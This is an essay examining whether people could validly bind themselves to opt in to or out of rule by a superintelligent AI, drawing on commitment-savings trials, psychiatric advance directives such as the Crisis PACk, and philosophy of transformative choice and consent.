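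*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a person who decides in advance how to restrict their own later spending. They then learn how badly they need money now, which nobody else can observe, and they also feel a constant temptation to overspend. The best plan would remove every later choice if there were no new information to come, and would remove none if there were no temptation. When both are present, the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings. For many common patterns of need, that minimum is the only restriction, and the person is free to spend as they like once they have met it. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be.

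The plan sets a minimum because some demands for cash are larger than any real need could be. Suppose a person's real need for cash now is never more than twice its average, and β is again 0.6. When their real need is 1.5 times the average, temptation makes them act as if it were 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5 times. Their earlier self knows that the need never gets that high, so the plan can refuse a demand of that size without denying anyone who really needs that much. Smaller demands could reflect a real need, so the plan mostly allows them and tolerates some overspending.

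In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov (2013) corrected two of the original paper's results. They showed that the best plan may include a penalty that destroys money, and that this penalty can fall on the person when their need is greatest. Even a well-designed commitment can therefore hurt someone who has a good reason to break it.

Applied to AI rule, the model suggests that people should bind themselves only on the parts of a choice that no plausible discovery could justify reversing. For example, a woman might bind herself never to let the AI alter her memories but keep the right to change her mind about whether it may read her X-rays. But Amador and colleagues assume that the person knows in advance every need they might have. With a superintelligence, people may be unable to guess what they could learn, let alone how likely they are to learn it.

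### What people did when they could bind themselves

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes a savings account that the researchers designed with a rural bank in the Philippines and offered to 710 randomly chosen clients. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, but clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28%) opened an account. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one than other women, so some clients apparently knew why they needed it.

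After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group that received the offer, including those who declined it, than in the control group, a difference equal to about four fifths of their starting savings. The estimate is imprecise, and average balances did not differ clearly from those of a third group, whom the bank had only visited and encouraged to save. But clients who got the offer were more likely than that group to have increased their savings at all. Half of the new accounts never received a deposit after the opening 100 pesos, and only six of the 62 people who had set a target amount reached it within the year. But when 110 of the accounts with a target date matured, the owners of 109 left the money in them.

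Under the account's emergency provisions, the bank would release the money to anyone who produced a hospital bill, a death certificate for a family member or official proof of having moved away. Nobody had used any of these provisions after the first six months. Release on proof works here because a bank clerk can check the documents, but a person who asks to leave AI rule because they have come to see it differently has no such document to show.

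In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested a harsher contract with the same bank. Smokers put money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back. If they failed or did not turn up, the bank gave all of it to charity. Only 11% of the smokers who received the offer signed. Those who signed deposited an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income, and 66% failed to quit.

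Even so, a surprise test after twelve months, when nobody had any money at stake, found 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more non-smokers among those who had received the offer than in the control group, where 9% to 15% had quit. The six-month commitment therefore seems to have had an effect after it ended. Giné and colleagues also note that the people who failed had deposited less, which limited their losses, and that some of them said they had at least cut down.

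John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found stronger signs that people were choosing badly. She gave 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines a personal savings plan and a free ordinary account. She then offered a random half of them an account that committed them to fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits, with a penalty for defaulting that they set themselves and that would go to charity. By the goal dates people had set, typically about four months later, the offer had raised bank savings by 429 pesos on average, compared with 148 for an account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested.

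55% of the people who signed up defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Most people either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan. If bad luck had been the main cause, defaults would probably have been spread over the whole period. John thinks many had set their penalties too low to overcome their lack of self-control.

In the worked example, a small mistake about oneself can have this effect. Suppose the person's β is 0.6 but they believe it is 0.65. They expect giving in to feel worth 10 − 0.65 × 15 = +0.25, so they decide that a penalty of 0.5, payable the next day, will stop them. At the moment of choice, giving in actually feels worth 10 − 0.6 × 15.5 = +0.7. They give in, pay the penalty, and lose 5.5 in total, when they would have lost 5 without the contract.

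John also tried to measure how well people understood their own bias. Among people with the same level of bias, those who understood it better were less likely to sign, but when they did sign, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. High demand for binding AI choices therefore would not show that the people asking for them had judged themselves correctly. In the other studies John compares, often fewer than half of participants followed through. For example, 20% of people who bet on their own weight loss won. J-PAL (2021), a research network that promotes randomized trials, reviewed 21 commitment savings products and concluded that none suits everyone.

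These mistakes cost little because people could pay to get out. A binding opt-in or opt-out that others enforced would remove that option. It would solve the problem of weak penalties, since no one could default, but people who had bound themselves by mistake would have to live with it.

### Binding other people

Elster changed his mind about the popular use of the Ulysses story to describe a constitution as a way for a people to protect itself against its own predictable bad decisions. Spinoza, whom Elster quotes in the second chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, gave the example of the Persians, who worshipped their kings as gods but did not let them repeal established laws. Spinoza cites chapter 6 of the Book of Daniel, which is an awkward choice because other men designed the law that binds the king, and did so for their own purposes. Officials who want to destroy Daniel persuade King Darius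 to sign a decree that will condemn him, and when the king tries to save Daniel, they remind him that he cannot change his own law.

By 2000 Elster had moved towards the view of the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this goes too far but is closer to the truth than the idea of self-binding. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. Founders who sincerely want to bind themselves will also bind later generations.

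The economic models do not capture this difference. Amador and colleagues apply the same equations to a person who restricts their own later spending, to citizens who cap their government's spending, and to a parent who makes a child stay in school. In each case one party sets limits, and another, who is better informed but biased, chooses within them. The mathematics works for the child as well as for the saver, although only the saver agreed to the limit.

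Suppose 70% of a valley's residents vote for a binding opt-out, and twenty years later one resident asks for the AI's medical care. If she voted for the opt-out, her neighbours can at least say that they are holding her to her own decision. If she voted against it, the majority bound her against her wishes. If she was born after the vote, she made no earlier choice that could outrank her present one, so precedent autonomy gives her neighbours no reason to refuse her.

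The people who voted for the opt-out may have had a good reason to bind one another. A community that wants to live without AI could fall apart if its members left one by one, because those who stayed would lose trade and their children would lose schoolfriends. Each member might agree to stay only if the others did too. Such a mutual promise is self-binding, but only for those who made it. Strotz noted that the common law has typically refused to enforce contracts that resemble selling oneself into bondage, and he compared the ethical question to whether a people should be allowed to vote itself into a dictatorship. A binding opt-in by a whole community would closely resemble that vote.

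Parents usually justify the decisions they make for their children by the child's interests. Compulsory schooling is a useful comparison because it sets a minimum and ends at a certain age. By that standard, parents might keep a young child out of AI rule, but the opt-out would lapse at adulthood unless the child renewed it. If a nine-year-old needed a treatment that only the AI could provide, the parents could not defend refusing it as self-binding. They would have to argue that refusing was better for the child.

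### A first and only choice

People who bind themselves sensibly usually know what they are guarding against. Seneca wrote about Romans who could not hold their wine and told their servants to take them home from parties. He also wrote about others who had learned how they behaved when ill and told people not to obey them in that state. P knew what to expect from his earlier episodes and Ulysses from Circe's warning.

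Someone choosing for or against AI rule for the first time has no past relapse to learn from, and neither does anyone else. They may suspect they will weaken, but they do not know when or why, or whether weakening would be a mistake. They would have to guess β for a temptation they have never felt. John's clients guessed wrong about saving money, a far more familiar problem.

New information also matters more in this case. People would probably learn most about such an AI in their first years of living under it, or next door to it. A change of mind is most likely to be justified then, so q may well be high. A woman who was 95% sure that nothing she could learn would justify reversing her opt-out would do well to bind herself, at least with the figures in the worked example. But it is hard to see how she could be that sure about a kind of government nobody has tried.

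An opt-in or opt-out limited to one domain can have better evidence behind it. A man who has repeatedly gambled away his savings knows that weakness well, and he may already have used a self-exclusion scheme to have casinos turn him away. If he asks the AI to look after his money and ignore his pleas on Saturday nights, he is guarding against a familiar lapse. He still has to judge whether the AI, which is new to him, is a good guardian, and his history with casinos doesn't help him do that. Nor is that history a reason to bind himself in health or education, where he has no such record.

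People who choose later will be better placed to decide, because they can ask neighbours who chose earlier what living under the AI is like and how often people regret joining or staying out. However, one person's experience is only a rough guide to how another would react.

The one serious argument for binding oneself before having any experience is that the first lapse might also be the last. If nobody who accepted AI rule ever wanted to leave, people could not learn from their relapses and would have to take precautions in advance. That would be a reason to bind an opt-out but not an opt-in, since people who never wanted to leave would not need anyone to hold them there. But the argument depends on knowing that their contentment would be a mistake, and people might also never want to leave a good government.

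A short binding requires much less foresight than a lifelong one. If a woman bound her opt-out for a year and q turned out to be high, she would lose at most a year of what the AI could have given her, though that could still be a great deal if she fell ill. After the year, she would know whether she had wanted to break the binding, and why.

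## Making a choice that is valid and can be carried out

Even a one-year binding requires a valid choice. If a man signs while he is ill, misinformed or afraid of a relative, his signature gives nobody the right to hold him to the agreement. A valid choice can still fail in practice if the wording is too vague to apply or the people who need the document never see it. Patients and clinicians have run into all these problems with psychiatric directives, and a pilot project in London developed a procedure for dealing with them.

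### Writing a Crisis PACk

Stephenson, Gergel and colleagues (2022), in *Preparing for Mental Health Act reform*, describe the Crisis PACk (Preferences for Admission, treatment and Care), a form that includes an option to self-bind. They developed it in 2020 and 2021 with people in south-east London who had bipolar disorder and had been detained at least once under the Mental Health Act, the law on compulsory psychiatric treatment in England and Wales.

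A patient first drafts the document, usually online, with a "supporter" from outside their treatment team. The supporter reads out the prompts, types the patient's answers word for word on request, and gives no clinical advice. The patient then meets a clinician who treats them, usually with a relative or friend present and sometimes with the supporter chairing. The clinician's job is to turn the patient's wishes into a plan that other doctors could realistically follow. Afterwards, copies go to the people who will need them in a crisis.

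On average, drafting took 38 minutes of the supporter's time, and the meeting with the clinician lasted 78 minutes. The whole process can take much longer. In a 2026 case report, Stephenson and colleagues describe a woman who spent several weeks on her document and was glad of the time to talk it over with friends and family.

Three parts of the finished document support self-binding. Patients state when they would want doctors to assess them for compulsory admission. They describe how they think, talk and behave once they have lost capacity, so that the doctors have more information than a general test provides. They also describe the harm likely to follow if nobody admits them.

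Of the 36 people offered the document in the pilot, 23 accepted, 17 wrote a draft and 13 finished. Health professionals had suggested it to 32 of the 36, and only four had seen the need for themselves. People with a right to refuse AI rule might also rarely use it if they had to ask for the form. Participants wanted clinicians to offer the document actively and more than once, and an opt-out would probably need to be offered the same way.

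### Capacity, information and pressure

The person must have decision-making capacity when they sign. Scholten and colleagues explain in their comparison of three jurisdictions that Dutch law requires an independent physician to assess it. In the Crisis PACk, a clinician records whether there is any reason to doubt it. Recording this on the day of signing is useful because a patient who later rejects the document may claim to have been ill when they wrote it, and capacity is very hard to assess in hindsight.

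Someone can have capacity and still be in no state to sign. The London team postponed one meeting because the patient's mood was so low that she had trouble imagining her recovery, although she could still make decisions about her care. Similarly, a man whose wife has just died of a disease the AI could have cured might pass any capacity test, but a careful supporter would still suggest he wait a few months before signing a lifelong opt-in.

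The person also needs adequate information, and written material alone rarely provides it. Participants in the London pilot seldom looked at the longer guidance documents but valued advice from someone in the room or on a call. The most important information was usually their own history. Participants thought that clinicians should offer the document to everyone who had been through a detention, but that only people who had accepted their diagnosis and had managed a crisis before might be ready to write one. One pointed out that after a first crisis, people may not yet know what set it off. According to *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness*, the form for joint crisis plans also has patients record what triggered their past crises, and what was good and bad about the care they got, before they reach the section on future treatment.

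Pressure can come from relatives. In focus groups that Stephenson, Gergel and colleagues (2020) held for *The PACT advance decision-making template*, a forerunner of the Crisis PACk, a psychiatrist described families who told patients that if they became ill again they would not see their children. A care coordinator remembered a directive that a patient had written with his or her mother; the two had a complicated relationship, and nobody could tell which of them had really chosen the instructions.

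Clinicians can put pressure on patients too, often without noticing. Participants in the pilot wanted the supporter to be independent because some patients do not trust their own care team. Independence matters especially for Black patients, who participants thought were more likely to have experienced discrimination and trauma in treatment. *People, process and power*, which looks at advance choice documents for Black people, also recommends independent facilitators. But excluding relatives and clinicians altogether would be a loss, since they often spot the early signs first, and patients in the pilot liked having everyone in the room together. The private drafting session is a sensible compromise because patients can work out what they want before anyone with a stake in the decision joins.

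If a person were choosing whether to be governed by AI, the AI would have the same role as the treating team, so it could not also act as the supporter. Neither could a company that earned money from each opt-in. A human supporter might be independent enough but would probably know little more about the AI than the person signing.

### Scope, triggers, review and records

A self-binding directive has to specify what it permits. Dutch law requires the patient to describe the circumstances in which doctors must treat them, the treatment, the longest time it may last and the conditions for stopping it. Vague wording leads to arguments about what the patient meant, but very detailed wording can stop doctors from responding to something nobody foresaw. Scholten and colleagues found that the worry about too much detail was strongest in Germany, perhaps because German law does not let professionals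 override a directive for the patient's own good.

The triggers have to fit the person. One member of the PACT focus groups gave the example of someone whose episodes end in running naked through the streets singing the *Marseillaise*. A day or two earlier, that person is drinking, smoking, sleeping badly, eating junk food and quarrelling. Plenty of people do all of this without becoming ill, so a general list of warning signs would be useless. Another patient had arranged for his mother to take his bank card once he had spent a certain amount within a certain time. His trigger is easier to apply because anyone can check it against a bank statement.

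Under a capacity-sensitive directive, a trigger only justifies an assessment, and someone still has to carry it out.

That person should be independent and act quickly. In England, two doctors and a specialist social worker must agree before a patient can be detained. In the Netherlands, getting legal authorization for treatment under a self-binding directive can take more than four weeks, by which time a manic patient may have lost the savings the directive was meant to protect. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles and called for pilot projects with independent review, alongside safeguards for informed consent, capacity assessment and drafting.

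The document also needs regular review. A care coordinator in the focus groups imagined a patient on a ward thinking they had meant to change that part of the form but never got round to it. In a Dutch trial, *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits*, patients and clinicians had to review each plan at least once a year. Someone with an opt-out could do the same, and each renewal would be evidence that they still meant it.

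Finally, the right people have to find the document. The Dutch researchers put each plan in the records of every emergency psychiatric service that might see the patient. In the 2026 case report, the team put an alert on the patient's electronic record telling staff that they must read her Crisis PACk, and sent copies to her GP, her family and a London-wide database. Even so, only a few of the professionals who saw her in her next crisis used it. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* argues that helping patients write directives and training staff will not solve this problem, and that the documents should be digital. Clinicians who find a document may still be free to depart from it. According to King's College London's *Advance Choice Documents Implementation (ACDI)*, a law of December 2025 requires clinicians in England and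 Wales to have regard to these documents but not necessarily to follow them.

An AI could presumably find any document instantly, so access would be less of a problem. But the record would need protection from changes by the AI, and someone other than the AI would need a copy to check it against.

### Trials of advance planning

Researchers have tested whether this kind of planning reduces compulsory treatment. Henderson, Flood and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry*, recruited patients from eight community teams in southern England and gave a random half of them the chance to negotiate a joint crisis plan. Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*, tested the plans with 64 teams in a larger trial known as CRIMSON. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022),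 in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, studied directives that patients in Lyon, Marseille and Paris wrote with help from peer workers, who have themselves experienced mental distress and psychiatric care. The researchers chose peer workers because health professionals might exert undue influence.

| Trial | Participants | Compulsory admission or treatment, planning group | Control group |
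|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | 160 | 13% | 27% |
| Thornicroft and colleagues | 569 | 18% | 20% |
| Tinland and colleagues | 394 | 27.0% | 39.9% |

The difference in CRIMSON was small enough to be due to chance. Thornicroft and colleagues found evidence that some teams had not fully carried out the plans and had merged the planning meetings with routine reviews that took little account of what patients wanted. *Advance decision-making in mental health* adds that some clinicians were ambivalent about planning, believed they already shared decisions with patients, or doubted that patients' choices would be realistic. These problems could plausibly explain the result, but the researchers arrived at that explanation after seeing it. The 2004 trial may also have overestimated the benefit. Only 31 of its participants had any compulsory admission or treatment, and the data were consistent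 with a reduction in risk of anywhere from 5% to 76%. Only 36% of eligible patients agreed to take part.

In the French trial, similar proportions of the two groups went into hospital (36% of the directive group and 40% of the control group). Every control patient admitted had at least one compulsory admission, while 17 of the 70 directive patients admitted went in only voluntarily. Just over half of the directive group completed a directive, and in a later crisis staff or patients used 29 of the documents and complied with 22. The directive group had 26 fewer patients with a compulsory admission, which is more than the number of directives followed, so part of the benefit may have come from the conversations with the peer workers, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

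*Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials, that found advance planning reduced compulsory admissions by 25% and 23%. Overall, careful planning probably reduces compulsion, provided clinicians take it seriously.

None of these trials tested irrevocability. A joint crisis plan has no self-binding clause, and the French directives had no formal legal framework. Compulsory admissions, the main measure of success, was also the wrong measure for self-binding, because a patient like P, who wants doctors to admit him by force at the first signs of mania, might have more of them under his directive and be pleased about it. To find out whether binding helps, researchers would have to compare patients who could revoke their directives during a crisis with patients who could not, and ask both groups afterwards whether they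 were satisfied with what happened.

### Choosing an unknown life

People deciding about AI rule would lack P's long experience of what he was choosing. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some ignorance of this kind cannot be overcome in advance.

Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can change someone. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise, such as the taste of durian fruit. A personally transformative experience changes what a person cares about most. Some experiences, such as having a first child, do both. Paul also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire, which cannot be undone. Friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful and that nobody can understand it without becoming one.

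On the usual account of rational choice, a person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Paul objects that a person cannot give a life a value beforehand if its value to them depends on what it is like to live it and they cannot know what that is like. Waiting until afterwards does not help, because by then their preferences have changed, and it is unclear why the new preferences should settle whether the old self chose well. Paul concludes that people cannot make such choices rationally by imagining which life they would enjoy more, but that they can decide whether they want to discover a new kind of life and become whoever it makes them.

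Richard Pettigrew replied that people can treat the value as one more thing they are unsure about. Suppose a woman values her present life at 3. She thinks there is a 60% chance that AI rule would suit her, with a value of 10, and a 40% chance that it would not, with a value of −5. The expected value of opting in is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, so she should accept. This method works well for choices like parenthood, because millions of parents can help someone estimate the odds. For AI rule, she would have to invent the 60%. If she changed it to 50%, the expected value would fall to 2.5 and she should refuse.

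Elizabeth Harman argued that testimony can fill the gap, since people can learn from others that an experience is worth having without learning what it is like. Testimony could help people who choose later, but it has a weakness that Harman had identified in an earlier paper. A teenager who has a baby will probably love the child and be glad she had it, but that does not prove she was right not to wait. For much the same reason, people who had lived under the AI for ten years might be sincerely glad they joined. Their reports would be more useful on matters that do not depend on their new preferences, such as how many of their children survived.

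In a third reply, Antti Kauppinen argues that what a life feels like is only part of what makes it worth choosing. A pacifist can refuse to fight without knowing what combat is like. Similarly, someone could refuse the AI because they think no ruler should have unchecked power, or opt in because they expect it to end hunger. Neither reason depends on how pleasant its rule would be. Paul also accepts that people can judge some unfamiliar experiences in advance, such as being eaten by a shark, and know that they should avoid them.

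These replies show that a person can have good reasons for a transformative choice, but not that the person knows enough to make it binding. Kauppinen's point helps most with an opt-out on principle, because almost nothing a person learns about daily life under the AI need change that refusal. It helps little when the refusal comes from a vague dread of being looked after by a machine. Paul's argument is also much weaker in a narrow domain. Letting an AI read one's X-rays is unlikely to change what one cares about most, whereas letting it raise one's children could.

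Consent in medicine requires less than Paul's argument might suggest. A patient can consent to a heart transplant without knowing what it is like to live with another person's heart. The surgeon only has to explain what the operation involves, its main risks and the alternatives. But no one can explain superintelligent governance as a whole even to this lower standard, because no one knows its main risks or how often they would occur.

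Participants in early drug trials are in a somewhat similar position. They can validly agree to unknown risks if they understand that the risks are unknown. They are also free to leave. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi medical experiments, lets participants end an experiment when it seems impossible for them to go on. A revocable opt-in can therefore be valid even if people don't know the risks, but a binding opt-in would also forbid them to leave.

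### Consent that narrows later choices

*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) identifies three reasons why consent to the use of personal data for AI training often fails. The chapter does not discuss superintelligence, but all three problems have counterparts in a choice about AI rule.

The scope problem is that people cannot foresee what an AI will do with what they give it. An actor who records audiobooks may find that the same model can use the voice for political endorsements. The chapter also retells the story of how the American retailer Target worked out that a teenager was pregnant from her purchases of vitamins and unscented products, and sent her advertisements for baby products before her father knew. A person who accepted the AI's help with money but refused it with health would have the same problem, because the AI could learn a lot about their health from their bank account. An opt-out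 for health would need to cover what the AI may infer and act on, as well as which services it may provide.

The temporality problem is that people consent once, but the system they consent to keeps changing. Developers retrain and adjust a model until the original permission has little to do with how it now works, which the chapter calls consent decay. Someone who opted in to an AI in its first year might, ten years later, live under a system that has rewritten itself many times. P's doctors may also change, but the mania they are treating stays much the same. A valid opt-in would therefore have to lapse, or at least come up for renewal, whenever the AI changed in ways that mattered to the person.

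In the autonomy trap, consent itself narrows people's later options. Borrowers who share their financial history help build systems that may be used to refuse them credit or housing. Recommendation systems that learn from someone's profile also shape how other people see that person, which can limit how they present themselves. Under AI rule, a woman who let the AI choose her training, job and town might find after fifteen years that she had no skills or friends outside the life it had arranged. She would still be allowed to leave, but she would have far fewer options than on the day she joined.

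Every serious commitment closes off some options, so this argument cannot be an objection to commitment in general. Ulysses gave up his freedom of movement on purpose, and he knew for how long. The argument is more persuasive when people don't know what they are giving up, or when an arrangement that looks revocable gradually becomes irrevocable in practice. Valid consent would have to include a warning about this, and perhaps a duty on the AI to keep the person able to live without it. That duty might be expensive, since it could mean keeping human doctors in practice for patients who hardly ever visited them.

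The chapter also points out that people with little bargaining power may formally consent without having a real choice, which it calls "manufactured consent". If the AI ran the only affordable clinic in a district, poor residents would opt in to get care, while rich ones could decide either way. It is debatable whether this makes the poor residents' consent invalid, since a patient with only one available treatment can still validly agree to it. The lack of alternatives is a better argument against holding them to their consent later, especially if whoever closed the other clinics also wanted more people to opt in.

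### What an opt-in or opt-out would have to contain

A person who wanted to bind themselves for or against AI rule could borrow most of the Crisis PACk's procedure. They would draft the document privately with an independent supporter, discuss it with someone who understood the AI, and deposit copies in several places. The table lists what the document would need and whether anyone could provide it today.

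| Condition | What the document would need | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | An assessment on the day of signing, and a delay after a bereavement or other shock | Yes |
| Information | The main benefits and risks, how much is unknown, and what the person would find hard to undo | Only for narrow uses that resemble existing AI |
| Freedom from pressure | A private session with a supporter who gains nothing from the choice, and a tolerable alternative | Partly |
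| Scope | The domains it covers, what the AI may infer from other domains, and an end date | Partly, since people cannot foresee every inference |
| Triggers | Checkable events or personal warning signs that call for an assessment | Only for weaknesses the person already knows |
| Independent review | A named assessor who can decide quickly and does not depend on the AI | No such body exists |
| Record | Copies that the AI must consult and cannot alter, with a date for renewal | Probably, for systems weaker than a superintelligence |

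The man who gambles away his savings could fill in nearly all of this for an opt-in limited to money. He knows his warning signs, he could set a spending limit as the trigger, and ordinary financial software would give him some idea of what to expect. He might allow the AI to block his account for 48 hours if he passed the limit, name his brother and an adviser as the people who could lift the block, and let the arrangement lapse after a year.

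A woman who wanted to accept AI rule over her whole life could not write a comparable document. Under triggers, she would have no past crisis to describe, and a phrase such as "if I stop being myself" would be as vague as the wording of a bad psychiatric directive. Under information, she could honestly record only that she did not know what she was agreeing to. Drafting the document more carefully would not help much, because the knowledge she needs does not yet exist.

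A lifelong opt-out from everything has many of the same gaps, since people who refuse are also ignorant of what they are giving up. Their refusal should still take effect. If a patient refuses an operation without knowing much about it, the surgeon has to offer an explanation but may not treat the patient's ignorance as permission to operate. Similarly, people who opt out of AI rule with poor information should be able to reverse their choice later, but their ignorance does not justify putting them under the AI in the meantime.

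How strict the standard for a valid choice should be depends on what happens to people who have not made one. In ordinary medicine, doctors generally don't treat competent patients until they agree. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI acts on behalf of everyone from the beginning, so a person whose opt-out was declared invalid would come under its rule without having agreed to it. If the designers also required full information before accepting a refusal, nobody could refuse.

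## Telling a passing change of mind from a lasting one

A person who has validly opted out may later ask to cancel the opt-out. The assessor has to judge whether each new preference will last in order to treat the woman with the sick child differently from the man who slowly gave up his beliefs. The only evidence is how the person seems today and what they said and did before.

Psychiatrists make a similar judgement when a patient with a history of mania refuses treatment. They can test the patient's capacity, look for warning signs that the patient listed while well, and compare the refusal with earlier episodes. After the episode, they can also ask the patient whether stepping in was right.

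### Capacity and personal warning signs

Severe mania nearly always takes away a patient's capacity to decide about treatment. In one study that Gergel and Owen cite, 97% of patients admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity. Patients often regain it in about a month, so an assessor who finds that a manic patient has lost capacity can reasonably expect a refusal of treatment to pass.

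But everyone in that study was already ill enough to be in hospital, and P, the former electrician, wants help earlier. In Gergel and Owen's capacity-sensitive model, P can specify how many of his early signs must appear before the team acts. The team then offers him the treatment he chose and assesses his capacity only if he refuses it. The assessor must take his list of signs into account, and a tribunal or court supervises any compulsory treatment.

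The list helps because P's signs, which include travelling and talking about philosophical questions, would mean little to a doctor who had just met him. Early in an episode, a manic person's opinions may be coherent enough to seem sound in a short interview. Gergel and Owen want the assessor to compare those opinions with how P has thought and lived for years. P cannot make this comparison himself during an episode. He recalls feeling well and believing that "everybody else is making a wrong diagnosis".

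Signs are much less reliable without an assessment. Gergel and Owen criticise the Dutch law then in force, which seemed to let doctors act on signs alone. One Dutch directive authorised six weeks of compulsory treatment if at least two of eight signs appeared. The signs included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents, and a "basic rejecting attitude". If each sign had an independent 10% chance of appearing in an ordinary week, at least two would appear in about 19% of ordinary weeks. Requiring four would reduce this to 0.5%, but doctors would have to wait longer to act in a real episode. The signs are not really independent, since people who host dinners in December are probably also buying presents.

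### Binding someone who still has capacity

Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, argue that if doctors wait for a patient to lose capacity before enforcing her contract, they can act too late. They are concerned with "spiralling", the period between being well and having a full relapse. They borrow the example of Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia, who stays well on medication until she decides she has been well long enough to stop taking it. She becomes distrustful, starts to hear voices, and ends up living on the streets until the police arrest her. In the first days, she might still pass a capacity test. Standing and Lawlor would let doctors enforce her contract then, unless there was enough evidence that she had genuinely changed her mind.

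They give four arguments, which they want readers to weigh together. First, competence comes in degrees, like skill at the guitar. Lucy may pass the competence test both when she signs and when she refuses, yet be more competent the first time. An assessor could either compare the two levels or set a higher pass mark for people who have signed a contract.

Second, they would favour the decision that better fits what gives the person's life meaning. For Lucy, that presumably includes her work, which a relapse interrupts.

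Their third argument is that the interference is temporary. If a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him, a passer-by may hold him back until he knows about the damage. After that, he may cross if he likes. Similarly, once Ulysses can no longer hear the Sirens, his crew could tell him that he is free to return to them. Standing and Lawlor add that Ulysses might well pass a competence test at the mast. He could acknowledge that everyone who tried to reach the Sirens had died, but say that he wanted to be the first to succeed and could imagine no better death.

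The fourth argument answers the objection that forcing treatment on someone is worse than failing to treat them. Standing and Lawlor agree that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it, but not always. A father who lets his baby starve acts as badly as one who smothers his baby. Doctors likewise have a duty of care to a vulnerable patient who asked them in advance for protection, so ignoring her contract could wrong her as much as treating her by force.

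The bridge comparison is weaker than it looks, because Lucy can say that she knows the risk and accepts it. A soft paternalist (someone who interferes only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary) would normally let her go then. Standing and Lawlor have to answer that spiralling makes her assurance unreliable, which depends on the first argument and on the doctors being right that she is spiralling.

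To tell whether a change of mind is genuine, Standing and Lawlor compare two ways a man called Jack might reject his Ulysses contract. In one, he makes an appointment to cancel it and explains why. In the other, the police have arrested him, a friend reports that he has stopped taking his medication, and he tells the psychiatrist that he no longer needs it. People whose condition is worsening tend to act on impulse and rarely make appointments. Standing and Lawlor also adopt a test from the philosopher Ryan Spellecy, who asks whether the person has rationally reconsidered the plan. Assessors look at how the person reached the new decision, not at whether they themselves agree with it.

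Both tests can go wrong, because some people only find out what they think of a plan when someone comes to carry it out, and others never get round to changing the form. Standing and Lawlor accept a small risk of treating someone who has genuinely changed their mind, partly because the treatment has a time limit and the patient can cancel the contract afterwards.

Gergel and Owen disagree with Standing and Lawlor about what should happen on a day when P is talking fast but still has capacity. Gergel and Owen would let him leave, although he may lose his car and furniture within weeks. Standing and Lawlor would have doctors treat him if he had signed a contract covering that situation. In practice they may differ less, because an assessor who uses P's own list will probably find a loss of capacity sooner than one who doesn't. A sceptic could object that an assessor who uses the list is raising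 the standard for capacity, much as Standing and Lawlor propose, without admitting it.

### Crises without loss of capacity

People with borderline personality disorder have intense, rapidly changing emotions and frequent impulses to harm themselves, but they usually keep their decision-making capacity even in a crisis. In Stockholm, some come to psychiatric emergency units and agree to admission only if it is compulsory, because they fear they will not resist suicidal impulses if free to leave. In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth argue against granting such requests.

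The article accepts compulsory care only when there is good reason to believe both that the patient lacks capacity and that the care will help, and it doubts both in these cases. Clinical guidelines advise against compulsory admission and against hospital stays of more than a few days, and there is no evidence that admission protects these patients from suicide. Admission may even make later crises worse, since patients do not learn to cope when doctors make decisions for them. The article concedes that nobody knows whether a single night's detention has these effects.

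Lundahl and colleagues take the opposite position on capacity from Standing and Lawlor. If a patient's competence is only slightly reduced, Lundahl and colleagues would treat her as competent. They warn that a competent woman whose doctors enforce her old wishes could become "a prisoner of her previous self". A trial might show that short compulsory stays save lives, which would weaken part of their case but would not remove their objection about capacity.

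They also consider the claim that these patients lack free will because processes in their brains cause their choices. If that justified compulsion, it would justify compelling everyone, since healthy people's choices depend on their brains too. Similarly, a general appeal to human weakness would justify overruling almost any change of mind, so anyone who wants to hold healthy people to an AI opt-out would need to identify something wrong with that particular change.

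The disorder also shows that a passing change of mind is different from a loss of capacity. A borderline crisis may end within days even though the patient was competent throughout. In advanced dementia, the patient loses capacity and the change does not reverse. Mania usually involves both incapacity and a passing change. The woman with the sick child is more like the borderline patient, because she has capacity and her change of mind is passing.

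### What people with bipolar disorder think

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to 20,134 people on its mailing list in late 2017. The response rate, including carers, was 5.6%. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against.

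The researchers then examined the reasons given by 565 of them, 82% of whom were in favour. This share is higher than in the full sample mainly because most undecided people left the question about reasons blank. Among people who took a side, support was 89% in the full sample and 88% among those who gave reasons.

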